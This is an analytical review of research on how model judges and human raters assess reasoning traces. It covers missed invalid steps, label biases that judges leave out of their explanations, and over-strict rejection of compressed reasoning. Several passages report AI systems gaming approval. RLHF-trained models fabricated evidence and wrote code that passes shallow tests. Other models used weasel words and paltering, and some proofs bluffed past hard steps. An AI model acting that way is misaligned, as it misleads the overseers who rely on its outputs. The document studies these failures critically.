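Letting a judge reason helps. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with "thinking" switched on and off. On the benchmark's reasoning pairs, the 4-billion-parameter model chose the better answer 77% of the time without thinking and 96% with it, using about two and a half times the computation. Thinking also made it less likely to change its verdict when the researchers padded the worse answer. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, also improved on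 the reasoning pairs but stayed below 50% on the hard chat pairs. The gain comes from thinking, since the comparison uses the same model in both conditions, but the benchmark's wrong answers were not designed to look valid.

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, test fluent but invalid reasoning more directly. They picked 450 mathematical solutions from the PRM800K dataset in which human labelers had marked every step correct. In each solution, a language model rewrote one step from the middle so that it still sounded plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it, for example by flipping a comparison or misapplying a rule.

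The researchers tested three judges in two ways. In the first test, the judge saw the solution up to the chosen step and decided whether that step followed. In the second, it saw the whole solution and had to find the first bad step, if there was one. They also ran both tests on the original solutions to measure false alarms.

| Result | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step: caught the invalid step | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
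| Single step: flagged the correct original | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole trace: reported an error in the altered trace | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole trace: picked the right step | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Whole trace: reported an error in the flawless original | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, did best overall. When asked about a single step, it missed 8% of the invalid steps and wrongly flagged about 10% of the correct ones. Given a whole trace, it still detected most errors, but it also reported errors in 40% of the solutions labeled flawless. Human labelers may have overlooked a few real mistakes in those solutions, but probably not in 40% of them. Its *d′* fell from about 2.7 on single steps to 1.8 on whole traces. If half the traces in a dataset had an error like these, about 9% of the traces it passed would be flawed, and about 30% of those it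 flagged would be sound.

The invalid steps that o4-mini missed had fewer mathematical symbols than the ones it caught. It detected 93–95% of swapped numbers and operators, but only 81% of moderate rewordings, which made up 37 of the 450 cases. A wrong number is easy to compare with the line above it, whereas a wrong sentence can sound like a natural next step. (In a case from *LogicGraph* (2026), model judges even accepted a step with a missing premise, which a formal verifier rejected.)

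These results do not show how o4-mini would have handled Tu's traces. Mittal and Arike changed only one step, so the later steps still fit the original and may expose the change. A model that makes a real mistake usually carries it forward, so the later steps are consistent with it. The comparison between judges also does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because o4-mini differs from GPT-4.1 in other ways. o4-mini dates from April 2025, so newer judges may do better.

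Plausible explanations can still mislead newer judges, at least when the judges reason little. Cai and colleagues ran their 2026 judges at the lowest reasoning settings available. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna resisted plausible explanations in the main test, but Luna accepted more wrong answers on a second dataset. When the researchers asked judges to reason before the verdict or tried several different rating scales, explanations still raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.08 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the main test. Reasoning before a verdict clearly improves accuracy, but no experiment here shows that it eliminates the effect of a plausible trace.

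### What judges leave out of their explanations

Many judges produce explanations with their verdicts. A developer can catch bad labels by reading these explanations only if they include what influenced the verdicts.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the ELI5 dataset and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench. After each pair, they added made-up labels, for example that one response dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. They then swapped the labels and measured how much more often each judge chose a response when it had the favored label. They also counted how often the judge's written reason mentioned the label.

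On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose a response 30 percentage points more often when it was labeled as new. On the stories, Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points. Neither model mentioned the date in any of these explanations. Across all the kinds of label, the average shift was about 18 points on factual questions, where about 10% of explanations mentioned the labels, and 23 points on stories, where about 2% did.

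On the factual questions, however, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3-235B in 57%, yet both models' choices still shifted by more than 30 points. On the stories, these rates fell to 0% and 5%. Mentioning a label also doesn't prove that it affected the choice. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its explanations for factual questions, but its choices barely changed when the labels were swapped.

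These labels are a different kind of cue from a fluent trace, and a date can legitimately matter for a factual question. The output format also put the choice before the reason, so the judge explained a choice it had already made. A judge that reasons first might disclose more.

Mittal and Arike saw a similar problem in o4-mini's reasoning about individual steps. When o4-mini caught an invalid step, it wrote that the step "does not follow" or contradicted what came before, but when it missed one, it wrote phrases such as "directly follows" or "a valid next step". Someone auditing the labels could not tell from such reassuring phrases whether the judge had checked the step or only found it plausible.

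## Human raters shown reasoning beyond their expertise

Human raters, like model judges, can lack the expertise to judge what they are shown. Researchers have run several experiments on how people handle reasoning they may not be able to check. None used the judgments to train a model, whereas the human step labels in PRM800K were used for training. In some experiments, people marked an answer or a trace as right or wrong, the same form as a preference label for a single output. In others, they only judged how clear, useful or trustworthy the text seemed.

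### Exam problems that most readers could not solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, come closest to testing raters who lack the relevant expertise. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each person judged whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems were correct. Four were right and four were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The session was meant to last about 20 minutes, or about two and a half minutes per problem.

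The researchers randomly assigned people to five conditions and planned for 25 in each (the percentages imply 24 in two of them). One group saw only R1's answer. The others also saw one of the following:

- R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of that trace
- an argument for the answer, written afterwards by DeepSeek-V3
- two arguments by DeepSeek-V3, one for the answer and one against it

| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy | *d′* |
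|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% | 0.2 |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Summary of trace | 65% | 52% | 56% | 0.3 |
| Argument for | 75% | 58% | 58% | 0.5 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% | 0.5 |

The rates for wrong answers can be calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures. Another of its tables lists them as 54.0% with a trace and 54.2% without one.

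In Palod and colleagues' study, the trace raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 percentage points and hardly changed acceptance of wrong ones. This doesn't support their conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right, because pure persuasion should have raised both. The *d′* values also count against that conclusion, since the trace did about as well as the two-sided arguments. They also say that traces significantly increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but in their results this share fell from 47.3% with the answer alone to 41.9% with the trace.

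The data don't firmly establish that traces inform people either. The researchers report no test of the trace against the answer alone, because they compared every other condition with the two-sided arguments. A rough test on the published counts, treating all responses as independent, gives *p* ≈ 0.03 for the increase in correct answers accepted but *p* ≈ 0.14 for the increase in overall accuracy. People who saw the trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

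### Arguments for and against

The two-sided arguments produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, at about 47%. To test this, Palod and colleagues used a regression that allows for differences between people and between problems. Compared with people who saw both sides:

- People who saw only the argument for the answer had 1.73 times the odds of accepting a wrong one (*p* = 0.017).
- People who saw the trace had 1.40 times the odds (*p* = 0.139).
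- People who saw only the answer had 1.39 times the odds (*p* = 0.156).

The study gives some evidence that two-sided arguments lead to fewer false acceptances than one-sided ones, but it doesn't establish that they work better than a trace or no explanation. Overall accuracy was significantly lower with the answer alone than with both sides (*p* = 0.032), but a simpler comparison gave a range of −2.6 to +17.0 percentage points for that difference. The researchers ran 15 regression comparisons and mention no correction for the number of tests, so one or two results near *p* = 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

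The quality of the opposing argument presumably matters. The prompt did not indicate whether R1's answer was right, so DeepSeek-V3 had to argue against correct answers too. In the paper's sample problem, R1 solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer lists mistakes that someone could make, such as misapplying a symmetry property, without identifying any that R1 made. Perhaps readers can sometimes tell a hypothetical objection from a specific one even if they can't solve the problem, but the study did not test this.

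### Readers who said they could not solve the problem

Before seeing R1's answer, people said whether they knew the answer immediately, might be able to solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. Their accuracy in judging R1's answer depended on this:

| Familiarity | Answer only | Full trace | Summary | Argument for | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer" | 80% | 64% | 79% | 77% | 62% |
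| "I might solve it" | 47% | 62% | 52% | 61% | 64% |
| "I cannot solve this" | 47% | 59% | 57% | 51% | 57% |

The advantage of two-sided arguments did not extend to people who said they could not solve the problem. In this group, those who saw the trace did best, and those who saw only the answer did slightly worse than chance. Of the answers that trace readers accepted, 43.9% were wrong, compared with 45.9% for people shown two-sided arguments and 54.3% for people shown only the answer.

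Few people claimed to know the answer, so the top row is weak evidence that explanations confuse people who already know it. The 64% for the trace could be as few as 7 correct judgments out of 11.

After each verdict, people said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the traces and 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, even though a different model had written the arguments without seeing R1's reasoning. When people found a trace helpful, they had accepted the answer 87% of the time, and their verdicts were right 56% of the time. When they did not find it helpful, they had accepted the answer 36% of the time, and their verdicts were right 67% of the time.

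One would expect this if readers treat the feeling of understanding as evidence of correctness, much like the weight on surface quality in the rater model. But because readers were asked about the answer first, having just accepted it may instead have made them more inclined to call its reasoning helpful.

### How students and mathematicians read proofs

Mathematics educators have studied a similar problem for decades. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) gave eight undergraduates four student-written arguments for the theorem that if *n*² is a multiple of 3, then so is *n*. Only one argument was a valid proof. Another proved the converse, that if *n* is a multiple of 3, then so is *n*².

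The students' first verdicts were right only about half the time. By the end of the interview, after they had reread the arguments and answered questions about them, about four in five of their verdicts were right. The students could therefore have checked more than they did at first. Selden and Selden concluded that such students tend to focus on surface features, and that their ability to recognize a proof may be more limited than they or their teachers realize.

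Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked the eye movements of 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians as they checked short proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time on the formulas. The mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests they were working out the unstated reasons why one line follows from another. A rater who reads straight through a reasoning trace may never work out these reasons.

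Even the mathematicians in that study sometimes disagreed about the same short proof. Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013) followed this up in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asking 109 mathematicians to judge a single argument from undergraduate calculus. Most rejected it, but a substantial minority accepted it, and those who did usually kept their verdict after hearing an objection that others had raised. Expert raters therefore still need instructions on how much justification a step requires.

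For *The Nonsense Math Effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked about 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of the research described in two abstracts, one from anthropology and one from sociology. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of them with an equation from an unrelated paper that made no sense in its new context. People with degrees in fields such as the humanities and social sciences tended to rate an abstract higher when it included the equation, while those trained in mathematics, science or technology did not.

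Eriksson's result is almost the opposite of what Cai and colleagues found with model judges, which became less willing to accept an answer when its rationale belonged to another question. The difference may be that those judges could detect the mismatch, while many of Eriksson's readers could not. Eriksson measured how readers rated the quality of research, not whether they accepted a wrong answer, so the result shows only that text a reader can't evaluate may still raise a rating.

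### Readable traces and useful traces

A developer might try to avoid these problems by asking raters only which trace is easier to follow. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) gives a reason for caution. The study used questions about overlapping periods of time, such as where a person worked while also employed at a certain university, and supplied the facts needed to answer each one. It compared R1's traces with summaries of them, explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards, and short rule-generated traces that only name the type of time relation and pick out the relevant facts.

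Four groups of 25 people each saw one kind of trace, with the same five questions, and rated it from 1 to 5:

| Rating | R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Rule-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I could follow each step" | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| "No major gaps or missing steps" | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand (lower is easier) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The differences between R1's traces and the rule-generated ones were statistically significant on every quality measured, including effort and frustration. People gave R1's long traces the worst score for missing steps, even though summaries leave things out. Readers who get lost in too much text may feel that something is missing.

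Bhambri and colleagues also fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on each kind of trace. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, while the rule-generated traces did worse than the summaries and explanations. A rater who chose traces by readability would therefore have favored the rule-generated ones, which were the least effective for training these models.

This doesn't mean developers should prefer unreadable traces. R1's traces also differ from the others in length and content, so the experiment can't isolate what made them useful. A trace's value as training material is also distinct from its correctness. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), a longer account of the project, reports that training models on deliberately wrong traces paired with correct answers did not necessarily make their answers less accurate.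 A readability rating therefore can't stand in for a judgment of correctness or training value. The study also doesn't show how people rate reasoning they lack the knowledge to check, because lay readers could easily answer these questions.

### Preferred formats and error detection

Presenting reasoning in a better format might help people find errors in it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six formats on 50 people recruited through university classes. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems in each format, and the researchers kept only the problems where all six versions reached the right answer. They then planted a single error in some of the reasoning traces. For each trace in this part of the study, participants chose the step they thought contained an error, said there was no error, or said they could not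 tell.

The main pattern appears in four of the formats. One is ordinary step-by-step reasoning, one begins with a plan, one breaks the problem into sub-questions, and one fills in a reusable template.

| Format | Overall favorite | Chosen as giving most confidence in a decision | False alarms on correct traces | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step | 22% | 8% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
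| Plan first | 26% | 32% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Sub-questions | 22% | 30% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Template | 14% | 12% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

People did not judge best in the formats that gave them the most confidence. They found just over half of the planted errors when the reasoning began with a plan, but nearly all of them when it was ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

The false-alarm figures are much weaker evidence. Each person checked one problem in each format, so each format received at most 50 verdicts, split between correct and altered traces. The gap between 7.7% and 20.8% could be the difference between two false alarms out of 26 and five out of 24. The gap in locating errors between the step-by-step and plan-first formats is too large to dismiss as easily, though the errors in one format may have been easier to find than those in the other.

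People's trust was also partly justified. When they rated each format separately, they gave step-by-step reasoning the highest score for how much they would rely on it, 4.04 out of 5.

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar gap between impressions and performance. In an experiment with 80 people and grade-school word problems, one group saw ordinary reasoning, while the other saw self-contained steps with labeled goals and premises, and could click on a step to highlight the earlier ones it relied on. People rated the structured version higher for ease of use (6.09 against 5.69 out of 7) and usefulness (5.83 against 5.43), but they judged only 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for the other group. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, so the structure may not have done any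 harm, but there is no sign that it helped. The structured responses were also about three times as long, which may have canceled out any benefit.

Most participants in these two studies could probably have solved the problems themselves. The results are therefore about how presentation affects checking, and people without that expertise might respond differently.

### Missing steps and a confident tone

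Some errors are harder to notice than others, even when the subject requires no special knowledge. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a model's reasoning about whether the behavior in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. Each person saw one scenario, with reasoning that was either sound or contained a planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction, or an invented detail. They were asked whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", then how much they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system.

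| Reasoning shown | People who reported an error | *d′* compared with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 |

About 60% of readers did not report the missing step. Contradictions and invented details appear in the text, whereas a reader has to work out what a missing step would have been. The wording of the question may also have contributed, since someone could notice a gap and still reasonably say that the reasoning contained no factual or logical error. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some omitted steps may have seemed too obvious to mention.

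The wording of the question mattered when the researchers gave the same task to models. The models caught 31% of omissions with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed the types of error, with no increase in false alarms. With a prompt aimed specifically at omissions, they caught 90% but also flagged half of the sound reasoning. The researchers did not try different wordings with people, so it is unclear whether a more specific question would help human raters as much.

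Tone had a smaller effect. Park and colleagues edited the same reasoning to sound hedged ("might", "possibly"), neutral, or confident ("definitely", "without doubt"). The share of people reporting an error was 50.4% for the hedged version, 47.0% for the neutral one and 40.5% for the confident one. Agreement and trust hardly changed.

The researchers describe this as confident language suppressing error detection. But the percentages are too low to be averages over flawed reasoning alone, and they fit averages that include sound reasoning. Some of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms, which would mean confident wording made people less ready to object in general. The researchers report that the effect was strongest for missing steps, so the drop probably also includes some errors that people would otherwise have caught.

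People who missed a planted error gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12 out of 7, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning. Those who reported the error gave it 1.99. A reader who missed the error would therefore probably treat the flawed reasoning as sound when giving a preference label.

### Training a model toward human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on what happens when developers train a model toward the approval of people who can't check its outputs thoroughly. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to answer questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and to solve programming problems from the APPS dataset. People then had three to ten minutes to judge each output.

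After the training, people approved more outputs, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 on APPS. On QuALITY's reading questions, the trained model fabricated evidence for wrong answers or chose it selectively. On APPS's programming problems, it wrote code that was harder to read and could pass the simple tests a person might run while failing more thorough ones. Even this experiment used people's verdicts only to measure the effect of the training, not as the reward.

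The results are now in doubt. In 2025, other researchers reviewed the code and reported on the forum LessWrong that bugs had made the training setup unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. The 2024 figures are therefore better read as an example of what could go wrong than as an estimate of how often it does.

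*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence that a model can win more approval while becoming less honest. After RLHF, the share of a model's responses that received the highest satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (the use of true statements to mislead). These results concern satisfaction and misleading language, so they don't show how often a rater would accept an invalid chain of reasoning.

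## Correct but compressed reasoning marked as wrong

Raters have to fill in the steps that compressed reasoning leaves out, and those who can't may decide the reasoning is wrong. Cautious judges such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected many correct answers in Tu and colleagues' experiments, but the experiments did not test whether missing steps were the reason.

### A valid step that a judge rejected

The problems in *LogicGraph* each consist of a list of rules and facts and a conclusion to prove. In one proof, a Qwen3 reasoning model drew a conclusion from three statements. Write *R*, *M* and *I* for the conditions that the paper abbreviates as ResearchTeam, MedicinalPlant and Infected. The three statements were:

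- *R* or *M* is true (a rule of the puzzle).
- If *R* is true, then *I* is false (another rule).
- If *M* is true, then *I* is false (proved in the step before).

The model concluded in a single step that *I* is false:

$$(R \lor M),\quad (R \to \neg I),\quad (M \to \neg I) \;\vdash\; \neg I$$

The argument is valid because at least one of *R* and *M* holds, and each rules out *I*. But the model didn't write out the case analysis, so a reader has to split the argument into two cases, follow each one, and notice that both rule out *I*.

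DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, acting as a judge, called the step invalid. In a second setup, the same model only translated the step into formal notation, and a theorem prover called Prover9 tested whether the conclusion followed from the three statements. Prover9 confirmed that it did. (A figure caption in the paper describes the judge as accepting the step, but the main text clearly describes a rejection.)

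This single example doesn't show how often such rejections happen. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp agreed with human annotators on 77% of steps when it judged alone, 87% when it reasoned first, and 99% when it worked with Prover9. These figures don't separate valid steps that the judge rejected from invalid steps that it accepted. The judges working alone also had reference proofs, so DeepSeek may have followed the step in this example but rejected it for not matching the reference.

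### How much a trace helps a weaker model

Roytburg and colleagues studied a related problem on a much larger scale, with about 84,000 traces from 12 reasoning models. To measure how much of a strong model's reasoning a weaker model could use, they took traces that had reached the right answer, cut each one off at successive points, and asked a weak model to continue from there. The weak models were Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). *Transfer utility* is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer, averaged over the cutting points.

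A trace that spells out each step should help the weak model early on, while one that jumps from the problem to the result may help only at the end. Every trace in the comparison came from a correct solution, so a low score doesn't simply reflect a wrong answer.

The problems came from MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and the LSAT (logic puzzles from the US law school admission test).

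| Model | Average accuracy | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 2 |
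| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked second to last in transfer utility. On MATH, it solved 96% of the problems with traces averaging 581 tokens (short pieces of text), and the weak models were right 35% of the time when they continued these traces. Kimi-K2 solved 93% with traces nearly four times as long, and the weak models were right 60% of the time when they continued them.

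Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the highest-performing models rank lowest for transfer utility. That is true of GPT-OSS-120B, but Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1 ranked third and fourth for accuracy and first and third for transfer utility. Across the 36 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was only −0.39. Transfer utility correlated more strongly with trace length (+0.68), so longer traces generally helped more.

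A weak model can also succeed by copying an answer already stated in the trace. When the researchers excluded cuts made after the answer appeared, Kimi-K2 fell from first to sixth on MATH. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 11th to 12th, so leaked answers in other models' traces don't explain its low rank.

GPT-OSS-120B's traces may well be compressed, but transfer utility can't establish this. The metric doesn't identify missing steps, and a trace could also score badly because it reaches the key idea late.

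### Weak checkers and false alarms

Traces that are hard to continue affect labels only if they are also harder to judge. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by asking weak models whether whole traces were fully correct. They used two kinds of wrong trace. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted an error into a correct trace and carried it through to a wrong answer. The second contained natural errors and came from problems that most of the models had failed.

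Their main result concerns *precision*, the share of traces flagged as wrong that really are wrong. If a checker flags 100 traces with 90% precision, 10 of those traces are actually correct.

On MATH with inserted errors, the rank correlation between a model's transfer utility and Phi-3-Mini's precision on that model's traces was 0.90. Long traces have higher transfer utility, so the researchers controlled for length, which lowered the correlation to 0.84. With natural errors, controlling for length lowered it from 0.87 to 0.48. This comparison included only 11 models, too few to distinguish 0.48 from zero.

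The absolute differences were fairly small, as the following results for five of the models show. The false-alarm rates were calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming that each test had equal numbers of correct and wrong traces. This assumption fits the reported overall accuracy.

| Writer of the trace | Correct traces rejected (inserted-error test) | Inserted errors caught | Correct traces rejected (natural-error test) | Natural errors caught |
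|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0% | 88% | 8% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 83% | 11% | 81% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4% | 77% | 20% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12% | 75% | 13% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8% | 77% | 14% | 35% |

In the inserted-error test, Phi-3-Mini rejected 8% of GPT-OSS-120B's correct traces and none of Kimi-K2's. This is the study's best evidence that hard-to-continue reasoning leads to false rejections. In the natural-error test, Phi-3-Mini rejected Gemma-3-27B's correct traces more often than GPT-OSS-120B's. Its precision on GPT-OSS-120B's traces was the lowest, at 72%, but largely because it caught so few of the wrong traces that false rejections made up a larger share of its total rejections. GPT-OSS-120B's traces therefore carried a considerable risk of false acceptance by a weak checker, and some risk of false rejection. GPT-OSS-120B's natural errors may also have been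 unusually hard to spot, since a strong model mostly fails on hard problems.

The relationship disappeared on GPQA. With inserted errors, the correlation with precision fell from 0.77 to −0.09 after controlling for length. Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on these science traces was 57% with inserted errors and 54% with natural ones, when guessing would give 50%. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that it lacked the necessary facts, which more detailed reasoning would not supply. Spelling out steps seems to help a rater who can check each step but can't work out missing ones, though it does little for a rater who doesn't know whether the steps are true.

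They also scored traces with three reward models, using 1,761 problems that all 12 reasoning models had solved. The scores were almost unrelated to transfer utility, with correlations between −0.09 and +0.02 for individual traces. Scores from the one process reward model were just as weakly related to it when averaged for each model and dataset. The researchers interpret these results as showing that reward models do not account for legibility. The results also mean that these reward models did not noticeably penalize correct traces that a weak model would struggle to continue.

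These results are all correlations between models that differ in many ways. A direct test would be to remove some steps from a correct trace and check whether the same checker becomes more likely to reject it.

### A judge that was hardest on long, late steps

Short steps were not the most prone to false rejection in *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026), though one might expect them to be if compression were the main cause. The paper compared GPT-5-mini's verdicts with human labels on 594,690 steps from PRM800K. GPT-5-mini marked 83.1% of the steps as sound and the rest as unsound, whereas the human labelers had marked 91.3% as correct.

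The next table gives the difference between the two rates for particular kinds of step. A negative number means the judge was stricter than the humans.

| Kind of step | Judge's rate minus human rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| First fifth of the trace | +2.7 |
| Verification | −11.9 |
| Computation | −14.6 |
| Longer than 200 characters | about −30 |
| Last fifth of the trace | −32.2 |
| Late computation | −34.4 |
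| Late restatement | −43.9 |

GPT-5-mini was much too strict with long steps and even stricter with late ones. In the last fifth of a trace, it marked 59.9% of steps as sound, while the humans marked 92.1%. It did worst on late restatements, which repeat something already established. A restatement adds no new inference, so missing working can hardly explain why the model rejected it.

Murugaboopathy and colleagues suggest three causes. The judge may grow more skeptical as the context gets longer, it may confuse a step's soundness with its closeness to the final answer, and later steps tend to be longer and more complex. They did not test these explanations separately. Because long steps are often also late ones, we can't tell from the figures how much length alone matters.

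These findings count against the idea that correct steps are more likely to be marked wrong when they are short. They don't rule out a penalty for compression, because the number of characters in a step is a poor measure of how much it leaves out. A 250-character computation can combine four operations, while "so *x* = 3" may omit nothing. Separating length from compression would require counting the inferences each step needs and comparing that with the number it states.

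PRM800K has three labels, and Murugaboopathy and colleagues counted neutral steps as unsound along with incorrect ones. This choice doesn't explain the overall finding that GPT-5-mini is strict, because counting neutral steps as sound would have raised the share of steps that humans rated sound and made GPT-5-mini look even stricter. But when GPT-5-mini correctly flags a step as unsound under this definition, the humans may have labeled that step neutral rather than incorrect. Human labelers also miss errors, so some of GPT-5-mini's apparent false rejections may be correct.

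### Why feedback changed only the judge's strictness

Murugaboopathy and colleagues then sent GPT-5-mini a message describing its bias. The message gave GPT-5-mini's overall rate of "sound" verdicts and the human rate, named the kinds of step it had underrated, and told it to be less conservative about late computation and verification. GPT-5-mini then regraded a separate set of 1,000 steps.

The gap between its rate and the human rate shrank from 7.8 to 0.9 percentage points, and its accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%. The published figures imply these counts:

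| Verdicts on 1,000 steps | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Sound steps rejected (out of 916) | 144 | 76 |
| Unsound steps caught (out of 84) | 18 | 17 |

The feedback nearly halved the false rejections, but the judge still missed about four-fifths of the unsound steps. Accuracy improved on a dataset in which 91.6% of the steps were sound, which favors a lenient judge. A judge that accepted every step would have scored 91.6%, better than GPT-5-mini after feedback.

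After rereading the steps, GPT-5-mini dropped 68 false alarms and lost only one true detection. When the researchers instead overturned verdicts at random to match the human rate, they lost far more true detections, so rereading may have helped the model choose which rejections to withdraw. But 84 unsound steps is a small sample. On a subset with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, where guessing would give 50%, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%, a change within the noise.

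This is because a judge that is told it rejects too many steps has a reason to accept more of them, but no new way to check whether a particular calculation is right. In the rater model described earlier, the feedback lowers the threshold *t* but leaves *d*, the difference the rater can perceive between valid and invalid reasoning, roughly unchanged. A simpler message giving only the overall gap worked about as well as the detailed one, as expected if the benefit came from the lower threshold.

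For the same reason, the feedback works best on a judge whose mistakes are mostly in one direction. On one set of web-browsing actions, it raised GPT-5-mini's agreement with the reference labels from 10.8% to 97.4%. On another set, balanced between sound and unsound actions, the share that GPT-5-mini judged sound was almost exactly right before feedback. Feedback raised its accuracy from 50.8% to 61.0% but left that share 38.6 points away from the true one. Murugaboopathy and colleagues therefore skip the correction when a judge's initial bias is small or uncertain, and undo it when a check on fresh labels shows no improvement.

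### The case for strictness

Mathematicians often have good reason to reject a valid step, although we have so far counted such rejections as rater mistakes. A proof is supposed to establish its conclusion, and a reader who has to invent part of the argument can't be sure that the writer knew the missing part.

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) take this view in their grading rules for *The Open Proof Corpus*. Their dataset contains 5,062 proofs written by six language models, mostly for high-school competition problems. The thirteen judges who graded the proofs had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. A proof passed if it deserved at least five points out of seven.

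Under the rules, a proof loses one point for skipping a step that follows with little work, so it can still pass. It fails if it calls a step trivial when the reason isn't immediately obvious, or if it leaves out a long algebraic computation, even if it outlines the method. In these cases, the judges had to assume that the model did not know how to derive the step.

The prompt instructed the models not to skip computations and warned that a judge would assume they couldn't explain anything they left unexplained. It also invited them to say when they were unsure of a step. A model that skipped a hard step therefore passed up the chance to prove it or admit the gap.

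Some of the proofs show why a judge might be suspicious of compressed reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a geometry problem from the 2004 Olympiad shortlist in more than 15 solutions, often to problems unrelated to geometry, including one about contestants queuing outside a restaurant. Dekoninck and colleagues noticed that these citations always came where the model seemed to be stuck. Grok 3 Mini, asked to prove a statement about every acute-angled triangle, checked the equilateral case and some numerical examples, then appealed to "the symmetry of the configuration" for the rest. A generous rater could easily mistake either passage for compressed reasoning.

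A response with a correct final answer can still be marked wrong because of its proof. On problems with a checkable answer, OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30% of its accuracy when the judges also required a valid proof, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8%. Part of that loss may come from correct proofs that skipped too many steps, rather than from bad reasoning.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 90 of a model's 100 steps are sound and 10 unsound, and that the model skips the working for 18 of the sound steps and 6 of the unsound ones. A rater who marks all 24 skipped steps as false is wrong about 18 of them, while a rater who accepts them all lets 6 unsound steps through. If training then rewards the model for skipped steps, it may learn to skip the working whenever it can't justify a step. If it did so for all 10 unsound steps, the unsound share of skipped steps would rise from a quarter to more than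 a third (10 of 28).

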